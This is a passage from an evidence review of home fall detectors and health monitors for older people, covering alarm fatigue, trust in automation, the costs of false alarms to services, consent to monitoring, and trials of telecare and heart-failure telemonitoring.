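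Later results conflict on whether false alarms also reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that they do, but note that Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found effects on both compliance and reliance. There is therefore good evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but it is uncertain whether they reduce reliance. Dixon and colleagues had only seven or eight students in each group, so their comparisons need some caution.

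In their experiment, the screen showed after every trial whether the student had been right, so missed faults were obvious. At home, though, a family may go a year without a fall and have no chance to notice a miss. When Manzey and colleagues gave people no way to check, everyone relied on the green light as long as it was correct at least 86% of the time. For most people at home, a day of silence from the monitor is correct more than 99% of the time, almost regardless of how good the monitor is. Families will therefore tend to rely on that silence unless someone tells them how often the monitor misses a fall.

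### Whether older people trust automation more

Students took part in all these laboratory experiments, so the results may not apply to people in their eighties. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites several studies in which older adults trusted and depended on imperfect automation too much. One possible reason is weaker working memory, which makes it harder to keep track of a system's past errors and think of alternatives. But the paper also cites opinion surveys in which older people viewed self-driving cars more negatively than younger people did.

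Another experiment suggests that the older participants relied too little on automation. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, 45 younger and 45 older adults searched X-ray images of luggage, and some participants had an automated aid. The aid flagged 90% of the targets and wrongly flagged 25% of the other images. It improved accuracy only for the younger group, although both groups thought it equally reliable. Asking people how much they trust a device may therefore not reveal whether they will follow its advice.

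*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* is a study of signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after participants saw the signals work, then fell to 4.04 after malfunctions. Older participants trusted the signals more than younger participants did (5.17 compared with 4.29).

Together, these studies give little reason to set up a monitor differently because of someone's age alone. Setting off a test alarm during installation and watching what the person does would be more useful.

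### From hospital wards to homes

The clearest evidence of alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Fewer than 1% of more than 11,000 alarms needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, and about 15% longer with each hour of a shift, but they responded to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms in about a minute. They probably used what they knew about the child and the type of alarm to decide which alarms could wait.

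Alarm fatigue can come from having too many alarms to answer or from learning that they are usually false. A nurse on a ward may face both. At home, which cause matters more depends on who hears the alarm, as the Neo Care trial of a sound-based detector shows.

The resident heard most of the alarms, more than three a day on average. The system failed in 65% of activations, for example by asking again whether the resident was all right after they had answered. Alarms this frequent and unreliable are enough to become a nuisance and hard to believe.

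**The relative or other caregiver** heard far fewer. According to Maher and colleagues, the device sent caregivers 299 unnecessary alerts because it had not detected or recognised the resident's reply. That is about one per household every five days, which is too few to exhaust anyone. But the device sent only four correct alerts, so about one alert in 76 was real. In 12 weeks, a typical caregiver would have received about 17 false alerts and no real one. The hospital evidence doesn't show how that caregiver would respond to the next alert, but the laboratory experiments suggest that much depends on how easily they can check whether it is real.

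**Remote nurses and monitoring-centre staff** receive alarms from many homes while doing other work, and may know little about the person. Their situation is closest to that of hospital ward staff, and to the experiment in which extra work made the cry-wolf effect return. They cannot look in on the person, so a reliable two-way voice link may matter more than another sensor.

### Feeling safer with an unreliable monitor

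Maher and colleagues interviewed eight people who had lived with Neo and one family member. Most spoke well of it, despite the constant activations. One called it "like a guardian angel just sort of watching over us". People liked not having to wear anything, and most would recommend it, though some wanted improvements first. One person had wanted a monitor because a friend who refused to wear one had died.

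Feeling secure has value in itself, but it is weak evidence that the device protects people. The same device detected only some of the falls in the trial and alerted a caregiver after even fewer. The interviews may also be too favourable, because only eight of the 18 households had someone who agreed to take part, the interviewer had been helping them with the device every week, and the maker was a partner in the project.

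False alarms can also lead people to switch a monitor off, as some Neo users did, and it then misses emergencies. One participant said that if it went off several times an hour, "you're going to pull it out the wall". A family member feared that a frustrated relative would find a way to unplug it. Missed falls also damaged trust. Someone whose partner fell without setting off the device was disappointed, because they had it mainly to detect falls.

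A larger American survey found a similar mix of satisfaction and doubt. The *2026 Medical Alert Device Usage Report* (2026), published by a website that reviews medical alert devices, surveyed 909 adults aged 65 or over. About 9% of them, or roughly 80 people, used such a device. Nine in ten users were satisfied overall, but only about half were satisfied with the accuracy of fall detection, and nearly half had experienced a false alarm. With only about 80 users, a result of 50% could easily be 11 percentage points too high or too low. Paramedics had twice come to one user's home because the user's cats walked on the device. Users' suggestions included fewer false alarms, longer battery life and better water resistance.

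False alarms seem to matter less to people who have never had a device:

| Reason for not having a device | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| **No health concerns** | 49% |
| **Living with others or not often alone** | 36% |
| **Not feeling old enough** | 32% |
| **Cost** | 23% |
| **Privacy** | 6% |
| **Worry about false alarms** | 5% |

A service that promises fewer false alarms may therefore keep more of its users without attracting many new ones. The survey does not count people who tried a device and gave it up, and they might give different reasons.

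### Anxiety after heart-rhythm notices

A false fall alarm usually ends when someone says they are fine, but a warning about an irregular heartbeat can worry a person for days because they cannot check it themselves. Rosman and colleagues surveyed 172 people who already had atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder (*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, 2024). About half used a wearable device, and these users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and used more healthcare than non-users. After an irregular-rhythm notice, about one in five users felt anxious, and a similar share always contacted their doctor.

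The survey cannot show that the devices caused the worry, because anxious people may be more likely to buy one. People without a diagnosis might also react differently, since a notice could be the first sign that anything is wrong. A doctor's visit after a notice may still be worthwhile, as it may lead to useful treatment.

A service can reduce the uncertainty by arranging a prompt review, like the 24-hour nurse review in the Dutch EQUAL trial. The notice could also give the next step and its urgency, such as "Your pulse was irregular this morning. This is not an emergency if you feel well. A nurse will call you by noon tomorrow." It should also include advice to call for help at once in case of chest pain or trouble breathing.

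### When people trust silence too much

A monitor can make someone less safe if they give up other precautions because of it. A man with a fall-detecting watch might stop carrying his phone into the garden, where the watch may be unable to call anyone if it has no mobile connection of its own. A phone is also a useful backup for people who don't use their alarm. In the Australian study of push-button alarms, two of the people who had long lies used a phone instead.

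Relatives might also phone or visit less because the monitor has been quiet. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a woman's only other contact is a phone call from her daughter every T hours. If she falls at a random time and cannot get up, she will wait T ÷ 2 hours on average for the next call. If a monitor brings prompt help for a share e of falls, the average wait is about

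(1 − e) × T ÷ 2

In the earlier worked example, a monitor brought help for 52% of falls. The table uses that figure.

| Monitor | How often the daughter calls | Average wait after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| **No** | Every 12 hours | 6 hours |
| **Yes** | Every 12 hours | 2.9 hours |
| **Yes** | Every 24 hours | 5.8 hours |
| **Yes** | Every 48 hours | 11.5 hours |

If the daughter halves her calls, almost all the benefit disappears. If she calls only every other day, her mother will wait longer for help on average than she did without the monitor. The monitor will still bring help quickly after about half of the falls, but after the rest her mother will wait a full day on average.

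The Neo trial and the American survey do not show how often families cut back in this way. The trial did not measure changes in phone calls, visits or phone-carrying, and the survey did not report them. The survey suggests, as a likely explanation rather than a measured result, that many Apple Watch owners may believe they are protected without having set up or tested the watch's emergency features. It found that 8% of device users, only six or seven people, did not know who would be contacted first if they pressed the button.

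A monitoring service can ask about these habits before installation and again after three months. A simple record of phone calls, visits and whether the person carries a phone would show whether the monitor had replaced other safeguards. The installer can also explain what to do about the monitor's limits, for example by saying, "This will miss some falls, so please keep phoning every evening."

Accurate information about misses may help. When the students in the plant experiment could check the system and had no extra task, they hardly ever checked a green light that was correct 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of green lights when the rate was 93%. The researchers had shown them the system's record. A family could get similar information from a statement such as "In tests, this monitor missed about one fall in five while it was being worn."

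### What helps people respond well

Responders should have a way to check alarms. The plant experiments provide the strongest evidence for this. An alarm could open a voice call and show when a sensor last detected movement, or it could go first to a neighbour with a key. The check should be quick and work even when the resident cannot answer. An image from inside the home would give more information, but some people will refuse a camera. A missing answer or unclear image should never cancel an alarm.

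**Alarms can show how likely an emergency is.** These likelihood alarms have more than one level, such as "possible fall" and "likely fall". Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which they improved people's decisions when people had no other information. The benefit could be large. If a monitor with only one alarm sound raises 100 alarms and 10 are real, a relative who answers 10% of alarms because 10% are real would catch, on average, one of the 10 emergencies.

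Now suppose the monitor labels 15 of the alarms "likely" and 85 "possible", and that eight of the likely alarms and two of the possible ones are real. The same relative would answer about half of the likely alarms and 2% of the possible ones. The relative would still answer 10 alarms, but about four of them would be emergencies.

People may ignore the lower level completely and so miss the two real falls in it. That level therefore needs its own response, such as a spoken question followed by a call from the monitoring centre if nobody answers. The labels also have to reflect how often alarms are real in homes like this one, and a detector's raw score may not reflect that.

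**A monitor should explain what caused the alarm.** Neo told residents what it had heard, such as crying. This let one participant work out that the dog was responsible, but did not make the interruptions less frequent. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) tested explanations with students who searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. After seeing an automated aid make mistakes, the students distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, but also increased trust in aids that did not deserve it. An explanation should therefore come with the monitor's actual record, such as "Two of the last 30 alarms were real".

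Users should be able to adjust a monitor's sensitivity, but they should also be told what it might then miss. Participants in the Neo study wanted to adjust the device to the sounds of their own homes and add a trigger word such as "help". Maher and colleagues suggest making it less sensitive to crying, screaming or whimpering in homes with dogs or young visitors, but warn that this could make it miss falls.

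In their data, crying, whimpering and wailing accounted for 1,393 of the 4,930 false activations and three of the nine falls that Neo detected. Ignoring those sounds would have removed 28% of the false activations, but also a third of the detections.

It is safer to let people choose how an alarm reaches them and who responds. One participant wanted family to come before an ambulance. A resident could choose a gentler first sound, or ask for non-urgent health messages to wait until morning. The monitor should show clearly when someone has switched off a sensor or changed an emergency setting.

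Families can agree in advance how to respond to alarms, so that a tired relative does not have to decide at night whether to answer yet another one. If responders cannot check an alarm and a missed event could be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving them clear orders instead of leaving them to decide each time. Airline pilots already respond to collision warnings this way. A family's plan might be to call the resident, call the neighbour who has the key if there is no answer after two minutes, and call an ambulance if the neighbour cannot get there within ten minutes.

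**Monitoring itself needs the older person's consent.** *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises Steven Blum's account of monitoring his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The device, Sensi, records coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. Blum asked for his father's consent, but Rowlands questions whether someone of that age can fully understand what he is agreeing to.

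A practical test of whether an older person can consent to being recorded is whether they can explain in their own words what the device records, who can hear or see it, and what happens after an alarm. Their age alone does not settle the question. Playing them a sample recording would make the choice more concrete than a form would. The family can then show them how to pause the recording and agree a trial period, after which the person decides again.

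If a person with dementia cannot make the decision, the family should follow the local legal process and choose the least intrusive monitor that meets the need. They should treat distress or repeated unplugging as a possible objection, even if the person cannot explain it. A less sensitive device that the person accepts may protect them better than one they keep disconnecting.

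## What false alarms cost call centres, clinics and ambulance services

Every false alarm sent outside the home takes up someone's time, because whoever receives it has to find out whether anything is wrong. How much disruption this causes depends largely on who responds. A neighbour can knock on the door in two minutes, while an ambulance crew may lose an hour and reach another patient late.

### Who answers and who pays

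Some monitors, such as the Apple Watch, call the emergency number directly. If the alarm is false, the ambulance service pays for the call handler's time and perhaps for a crew, and other callers may wait longer. Apple pays for none of this, so it has less reason to prevent false calls than a company that has to answer them itself.

South Korea's emergency service for older and disabled people, many of whom live alone, also calls the emergency number, 119, but adds a check by phone. According to the official manual, *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* (2026), when someone presses the button or a sensor detects smoke or a fall, a spoken message gives the person about 15 seconds to cancel. The system then calls 119 and notifies support staff, who phone the person. If nobody answers, the staff try a video call, neighbours, relatives or care workers, and visit if necessary. The 119 call does not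 wait for this check, so someone who cannot speak loses no time, but a false alarm can occupy both the fire service and the support staff.

If the wearable measures 40 heartbeats a minute or fewer, the newest equipment prompts the person to press the emergency button if they need help, instead of calling for help automatically. This avoids false calls from a badly fitting device, but someone who has collapsed may be unable to press the button.

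When alarms go to a monitoring centre, a false one usually takes a few minutes of an operator's time, which users or public bodies pay for through the subscription. It may also create work for other services. In the Swedish municipality described in *A matter of participation*, where about 2,460 older people have a mobile alarm, operators without medical training forward alarms to municipal care staff and can alert the ambulance service if the person asks for an ambulance. If the operator cannot tell that an alarm is false, it may take a care worker away from a planned visit, so another client waits for a meal or a wash.

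False alarms that go to relatives take up their time, even though nobody sends a bill. A daughter who drives half an hour each way to check on one false alarm a fortnight spends 26 hours a year driving. If she cannot go, she may call an ambulance, and the emergency service then bears the cost.

### What an Italian alarm centre recorded

*Evaluation of a Telemergency Service for Older People Living at Home* (Casabona, Campagna and colleagues, 2023) examined 28 months of records from a centre near Turin. The centre received 48,874 messages from 720 users, or about 57 a day, including device tests, low-battery notices and accidental presses. The researchers identified 932 real events, most of which were not emergencies.

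| Reason for the call | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for a service, mostly transport to medical appointments** | 409 | 44% |
| **Support call, nearly always to talk to someone** | 223 | 24% |
| **Medical problem** | 168 | 18% |
| **Fall** | 132 | 14% |

The centre therefore dealt with 300 emergencies, or about one every three days. It sent an ambulance for 118 of the medical problems and 71 of the falls, or about one ambulance for every 260 messages. This ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because the study does not count false alarms separately and several messages could concern the same event. The article's abstract states that every medical problem needed an ambulance, but the article's results do not support this.

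All the devices had fall sensors, but automatic alarms alerted the centre to only six of the 132 falls. The sensors did not necessarily miss the other 126, since a person who presses the button straight away may reach the centre before the automatic alarm does. Caregivers raised the alarm for 43 falls.

The study compares people who paid for the service themselves with people whose fees a public authority covered. Among the 315 users who had a real event of some kind, about 27% of the private users and 29% of the public ones had at least one recorded fall. These similar percentages could hide a higher risk of falling among public users, who were frailer. Public users could order transport through the service as part of their package, so a person who never fell could enter the sample by asking for a lift to the doctor. A private user who phoned a taxi instead would not appear. Of all 720 users,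 89 (12%) had a recorded fall.

### Ambulance trips avoided in Australia

MePACS, an alarm service in the Australian state of Victoria, assesses each call and can ask a relative or carer to help instead of sending an ambulance. Wang, Srikanth and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Quantifying the economic benefit of the personal alarm and emergency response system* that the service avoided about a third of ambulance attendances. Over a year, 18,421 clients raised 7,856 alarms for falls or medical events. The researchers estimated that the service saved A$76.80 per client, or about A$180 per emergency alarm, after its running costs.

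That estimate compares alarm users with a simulated group of similar people without alarms. The simulation, based on published ambulance figures, assumes that these people call the emergency number when they have an emergency. In reality, someone without a pendant might ring a neighbour, or get up after a while without help.

Suppose the simulated group would have needed 900 ambulances and MePACS sent 600. If a third of the clients would never have called an ambulance, the correct figure for comparison is also 600, and the service avoided none. The reported margin of error, A$60 to A$93.60, probably does not cover this possibility, because it was calculated on the assumption that the simulated group's behaviour is correct.

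The estimate could also be too low because it compares only ambulance costs. Without a pendant, some people would lie on the floor for hours and need a longer hospital stay. A comparison with a matched group of real people, like the one in the French PRESAGE CARE study, would be more convincing. An independent check would also be useful because two of the researchers work for MePACS.

### How many false calls reach emergency services

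Emergency services seldom publish call counts by device. In Gwangju, South Korea, silent calls and misdials made up 77,868 of the 289,597 emergency calls in 2024, or 27%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Significant Decrease in Unanswered and Misconnected 119 Emergency Calls in Gwangju* (2025). Accidental calls from phones in pockets could account for most of these, so the total does not show how many came from watches or home sensors.

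Users of a Korean smart-speaker service for older people living alone made 328 emergency voice calls between May 2019 and April 2020. About one in 14 of these calls (23) led to a rescue by the 119 emergency service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Calling 119 after shouting 'Save Aria'... AI Care Saves 23 Elderly People*. The other 305 calls should not all be counted as false alarms, because some callers may have needed advice or reassurance.

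The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (2018) reported in *사물인터넷을 활용한 독거노인 고독사 예방* that the national home-sensor service, then using an earlier version of its equipment, responded to 5,199 emergencies among about 84,000 people in 2016, nearly twice as many emergencies as in 2013. Of these, 3,338 were emergency calls and 1,777 came from fire detectors. The institute did not count false calls, but it warned that long absences and pets could make the system show an emergency when there was none, and that faulty equipment could keep crews from reaching a real one in time.

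Staff now have to record whether each event was real, so the service should be able to work out its false-alarm rate. Under the 2026 manual, an event is a real emergency if the person reports harm to their health or property, and a false alarm if it came from an oversensitive sensor, a mistake or a malfunction. But a woman who slid to the floor unhurt and could not get up might be recorded as a false alarm, even though she needed help.

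Busan Metropolitan City reports that its own monitoring service for people living alone cut unnecessary 119 dispatches by 80.43% between 2023 and 2025. A buyer would need to know the number of dispatches before and after, and whether the extra checks delayed help in any real emergency.

National counts of false alarms are also hard to find for UK telecare. Telecare there has about 1.8 million users, so even one false alarm per person per year would mean nearly 5,000 a day. Most would go to monitoring centres, which can resolve many by talking to the person.

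Calls that bypass such a centre would add to ambulance crews' already heavy workload. Crews in Wisconsin responded to more than 140,000 falls in 2024, 21% of ambulance runs from emergency calls, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *DHS Reports Increase in Fall-related Emergency Medical Services Calls Statewide* (2025). If 100,000 people wore a device that made one false emergency call each a year, and each call brought a crew, the extra runs would equal about 70% of those fall responses. At the false-call rates reported for Google's loss-of-pulse feature, they would equal 3–9%.

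### Staffing a clinic with 100 patients

Monitors of vital signs can produce far more alarms than a fall detector. The staff time they need each day is

patients × average alarms per patient × minutes per alarm ÷ 60

In the Copenhagen study, the median number of alarms per patient per day was five with the study's filters and 74 without them. A clinic with 100 patients that spent five minutes on each alarm would spend about 42 hours a day on alarms with the filters and about 617 without them. If a nurse can spend seven hours of a shift on alarms, the clinic would need six nurses a day with the filters and about 88 without them.

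Even the lower figure is probably too small, because staffing depends on the total number of alarms, which is the number of patients multiplied by the mean, not the median. Suppose 90 patients have five alarms a day each and the other ten have 45 each. The median is still five, but the mean is nine, so there are 900 alarms a day, which take 75 hours to handle.

The invented example is close to what happened in Copenhagen, where Sigvardt and colleagues found that a few patients produced much of the alarm load. Adding up their averages for each type of alarm after filtering gives a mean of roughly nine a day, compared with the median of five. In the Italian service, one person made 312 support calls in 28 months, more than all the other users in the analysis combined. Phoning such a person every morning may cost less than waiting for them to call.

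False alarms also delay the response to real ones. Handling 900 alarms a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, keeps an average of 3.1 people busy. A clinic that planned around the median handling time would expect to need only 1.7 people and might put two on duty, who would fall further behind every hour. The table uses Erlang C, a standard formula for call-centre queues, which assumes that alarms arrive at random and that some take much longer to handle than others.

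| Staff on duty | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait across all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 56% | 3 minutes 13 seconds |
| **5** | 27% | 43 seconds |
| **6** | 12% | 12 seconds |

Four people can handle the work, but a real emergency would often have to wait while they dealt with false alarms. The clinic also needs more staff at busy times. Alarms in Copenhagen peaked at around seven in the evening, when many clinics have only a few people on duty.

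### The cost of each emergency caught

A simple formula combines the cost of the equipment with the cost of false alarms:

cost per emergency caught = (K + F × h) ÷ (E × s)

Here K is the yearly cost of the equipment and connection for one person, F is the number of false alarms a year, and h is the cost of handling each one. E is the number of emergencies a year, and s is the end-to-end sensitivity, the share of emergencies that lead to help arriving. The formula leaves out the cost of the help itself, which the person needs with or without a monitor.

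Suppose K is €200, F is 20, h is €5, E is 1 and s is 50%. Each emergency caught then costs (200 + 100) ÷ 0.5, or €600. The next table changes one input at a time. The prices are invented, but the ranges for falls and false alarms come from the studies described earlier.

| Input | Range | Cost per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end sensitivity** | 40% to 80% | €750 to €375 |
| **Equipment and connection** | €100 to €300 a year | €400 to €800 |
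| **False alarms** | 7 to 440 a year | €470 to €4,800 |
| **Emergencies** | 0.4 to 8 a year | €1,500 to €75 |
| **Handling one false alarm** | €5 for a phone call to €300 for an ambulance | €600 to €12,400 |

The cost varies about twentyfold depending on how often the person has an emergency and who deals with the false alarms. Doubling the detector's sensitivity only halves it. A commissioner with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by offering monitors to people who fall often, and by having someone phone before an ambulance leaves, than by paying for a slightly better detector.

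Monitors that call the emergency number directly can still be affordable if false calls are rare enough. One unnecessary €300 ambulance trip every eight years costs about €38 a year, which is less than the €100 cost of 20 false alarms a year that are each settled by a phone call.

The Italian records allow a rough check against real prices. Private users paid €25 a month. If all 720 users had paid this for the full 28 months, the fees would have come to €504,000, or €1,680 for each of the 300 emergencies. The true figure was probably lower, because many people left during that time. The fee also paid for twice-weekly phone calls to users.

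### What a false alarm costs the older person

The prices above do not include the effects on the resident. If nobody answers the door and no one nearby has a key, a crew may force it open. The resident may then have to pay for the repair and spend a night with a door that does not lock. A key safe or a neighbour with a key would prevent most of this.

An ambulance crew that finds a confused person alone at night may take them to hospital as a precaution, even if the alarm was false. The person could spend hours in an emergency department and miss their usual medicines. They may also be less willing to press the alarm button next time.

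If twenty false alarms a year were spread evenly around the clock, about seven would come between 10pm and 6am. After an alarm, night staff in Korea try to reach the person on at least two of three devices (mobile phone, landline and home unit). If the service then phones the person's daughter, two people lose sleep. A family choosing its cost ratio should count lost sleep as well as money.

Services can record how often a false alarm leads to a forced door, a hospital visit with no treatment or a call during the night. Without those records, a service might save staff time by sending ambulances more readily and not notice the harm to its clients.

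### When a call about a false alarm helps

A false alarm can also lead to a useful conversation. An operator who phones about a dropped pendant may learn that the person fell yesterday and told nobody, or has stopped eating. In Korea, a check after a malfunction counts towards the routine contact each client gets, normally a phone call every three months and a visit every six. False alarms can therefore replace up to four calls a year that staff would have made anyway, but phone checks beyond that don't save staff any work.

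Calls can be important even when they end without a trip to hospital. In *Refusal of Emergency Medical Transport After a Fall*, Barr, Selman and colleagues (2025) studied people in New Jersey who called an ambulance after a fall and then declined to go to hospital. Their average age was 66. Their falls were real, but an ambulance service might record the journeys as unnecessary. Of the 47 people who needed an ambulance again within 30 days, 31 (66%) also visited an emergency department in that time, compared with 7 of the other 69 (10%).

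Part of that difference comes from the comparison itself, because the second ambulance call may itself have ended in the emergency department. Repeat calls are still a practical reason to arrange a falls assessment, especially because people often do not tell their doctor about a fall. Eighteen people accounted for 63 of the 194 calls in the study, so a service could start with the few people who call most often.

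The benefits of such conversations do not justify leaving a detector oversensitive. If one false alarm in 50 uncovered an unreported fall, a service would handle 50 false alarms, some at night, for each one it found. A weekly phone call at a time the person chooses could uncover the same fall without waking anyone.

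## How to test whether a monitor improves health

Detecting a fall improves a person's health only if someone comes sooner than they otherwise would and the earlier help leads to a better outcome. Accuracy tests measure neither, so researchers have to compare people who have a monitor with similar people who do not.

### Why an accurate detector may change nothing

Help may already come quickly without a monitor. De San Miguel and colleagues compared their 157 Australian buyers of push-button alarms with 65 people who asked about an alarm but did not buy one. The non-buyers had 71 emergencies in a year. Someone else was present in 46% of these, when an alarm would save little time, and the person phoned for help in another 35%. One non-buyer and three buyers had a long lie, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time in hospital. The buyers were three years older on average, which could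 hide a small benefit from the alarms.

An alarm may also bring help sooner but still too late. Hospitals use bed alarms so that a nurse can reach a patient before they fall. Nurses who are outside the room take an average of 65 seconds to respond, according to research cited in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). A patient can stand up and fall in much less time than that. With other warnings, the problem is that the treatment that follows may do little. In the LOOP trial, implanted monitors led to many more diagnoses of atrial fibrillation but no clear reduction in strokes.

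Finally, staff may not act on an alarm, or may find nothing to do. *Effect of Home-Based Telemonitoring Using Mobile Phone Technology* (Scherr, Kastner and colleagues, 2009) reports on MOBITEL, an Austrian trial in which heart-failure patients sent in their weight, blood pressure and heart rate every day. Doctors received 375 alarms, contacted patients 170 times and changed their medicines 55 times, or about once for every seven alarms.

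### Trials in people's own homes

The largest telecare trial is England's Whole Systems Demonstrator. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues followed 2,600 people with social care needs, whose average age was 75 (*Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, 2013). They randomised general practices, so everyone from the same practice was meant to get the same care. The telecare group received a pendant and an average of about four other devices, most of them linked to a monitoring centre.

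Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group went into hospital. The difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a 13% relative reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes the 17.5% reduction the trial was designed to detect. Deaths, moves into care homes and care costs were also similar in the two groups.

The trial is good evidence that this package did not greatly reduce admissions, but weak evidence about fall detectors, because only 23% of the telecare group had one. Falls caused about 19% of emergency admissions in the comparison group (0.11 of 0.57 per person). If people with detectors fell as often as everyone else, preventing all their fall admissions would have cut the telecare group's emergency admissions by only about 4%. Even that is unrealistic, because a detector does not prevent the fall. Some of the comparison group also had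 pendant alarms.

Trials of newer AI monitors in private homes are rare. Two studies published in 2025 come closest, and neither found a lasting benefit. In *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025) randomised 195 older Australians to receive usual care, either alone or with motion, door and sleep sensors. Software learned each person's routine over 21 days. If it flagged unusual activity on two days in a row, care staff contacted the person or their case manager.

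After six months, the monitored group scored 0.045 points higher on a quality-of-life scale that runs from −0.17 to 1. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 0.08, which they considered clinically significant. By 12 months the gap had shrunk to 0.031, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people withdrew and the researchers excluded some surveys, mainly because of the pandemic, so the analysis covered only 130 people. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate their quality of life.

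The other study, in Berlin, was not randomised. Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, gave 180 people a fall-detecting necklace, eight motion sensors and access to a staffed service that checked the data daily. They compared this group with 708 similar people from health insurance records. The monitored group had 11% fewer emergency contacts but 23% more hospital stays, and both differences could be due to chance.

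Of the Berlin system's 1,897 alarms, 22 were emergencies that needed help. Fourteen of these emergencies led to a hospital stay, out of roughly 140 stays in the monitored group that year. Even a perfect response to every alarm could therefore have had little effect on total admissions. Daily checks of the sensor data led to 14 further alarms, none of which had any consequences.

The Dutch EQUAL trial of smartwatches is a more encouraging recent example, but it showed earlier diagnosis, not better health.

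### Why one heart-failure trial succeeded

Heart failure is the best condition for studying what makes monitoring work, because researchers have run several large trials of similar systems. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* gives the results of two American trials, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* covers Germany's TIM-HF, and *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* reports England's REM-HF. TIM-HF2 was a second German trial.

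| Trial | Patients | Monitoring and response | Result with monitoring and with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tele-HF** | 1,653 | Patients answered automated phone questions daily, and clinicians reviewed the answers | 52.3% and 51.5% died or returned to hospital within 180 days |
| **BEAT-HF** | 1,437 | Patients took daily readings, and call-centre nurses responded | 50.8% and 49.2% returned to hospital within 180 days |
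| **REM-HF** | 1,650 | Implanted heart devices sent data to clinic staff | 42.4% and 40.8% died or had an unplanned cardiovascular admission |
| **TIM-HF** | 710 | Patients took daily readings, and a specialist centre responded day and night | No difference in deaths |
| **TIM-HF2** | 1,538 | Patients took daily readings, and a specialist centre responded day and night | 4.9% and 6.6% of days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission |

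TIM-HF2 also found fewer deaths, at 7.9 per 100 patients a year with monitoring and 11.3 without. Its centre had heart-failure specialists and nurses available at all hours, and *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a review of the German programme, calls it a "virtual emergency department". This staffing may explain some of the difference in deaths, but it cannot explain all of it, because TIM-HF had the same kind of centre and found no benefit.

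An analysis of TIM-HF's results had suggested that some patients might benefit more than others, so the second trial, TIM-HF2, took only people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the past year and excluded those with major depression. Its patients were more likely than TIM-HF's to have a crisis that the centre could prevent, and probably more likely to keep sending readings.

Some of the failures may be due to patients not using the equipment regularly. In Tele-HF, one in seven patients in the monitored group never used the system, and by the end only 55% were still using it at least three times a week. In BEAT-HF, only about half the patients used the equipment regularly, although *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) reported some improvement in quality of life. But regular data are not enough.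 In REM-HF, the implants needed little effort from patients and few people dropped out, yet monitoring made no difference.

The most likely explanation for TIM-HF2's result is that the trial combined patients at high risk, reliable daily readings and specialists who could act at once. No trial has separated these features, so nobody knows which matters most. Chance may also have contributed, because the main result only just reached statistical significance. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and readmissions.

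Good staff may also improve patients' health without any sensors. In *Telemonitoring With Case Management for Seniors With Heart Failure* (2011), nurses managed the care of both groups, and adding telemonitoring made no detectable difference to illness or deaths. If nurses had managed only the monitored group's care, any benefit from their work might have been mistaken for an effect of telemonitoring.

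### Bed sensors in hospitals and care homes

Trials of bed alarms show that using more alarms does not necessarily reduce falls. In a study published in 2012, Ronald Shorr and colleagues randomised 16 units of an American hospital, covering 27,672 patients. The units they encouraged to use alarms did so on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with two on the other units, but did not have lower fall rates.

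Opinder Sahota's team randomised 1,839 patients on acute wards in Nottingham to test whether pressure sensors on beds and chairs, which warn nurses, reduce bedside falls. The sensors seemed sensible because more than half of older patients' falls on such wards happen at the bedside (Vass, Sahota and colleagues, 2009, *REFINE (Reducing Falls in In-patient Elderly)*). The sensor group had 8.7 bedside falls per 1,000 bed-days and the comparison group had 9.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

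*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) searched more widely and reviewed 33 studies from hospitals and care homes. It also found that detection systems did not consistently reduce falls or injuries. One trial recorded 44% fewer injurious falls and another recorded 60% more, but both results could be due to chance.

In a study of 18 Melbourne wards, Pu and colleagues tested the effect of removing alarms rather than adding them. They found that using fewer alarms increased falls by no more than two per 1,000 bed-days, the limit that hospital representatives had set in advance, though the result only just met it. Removing all alarms might have caused up to 3.7 extra falls per 1,000 bed-days, so its safety remains uncertain. Patients on wards that aimed to remove all their alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less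 often.

These trials tested whether an alarm can prevent a fall, not whether a home detector can shorten the wait for help afterwards. Some evidence suggests that detection can shorten the wait where staff are nearby. *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* cites an AI video system that reduced time on the ground and brought staff sooner after falls that nobody saw. This benefit may not extend to people who live alone, since they may have nobody nearby to help.

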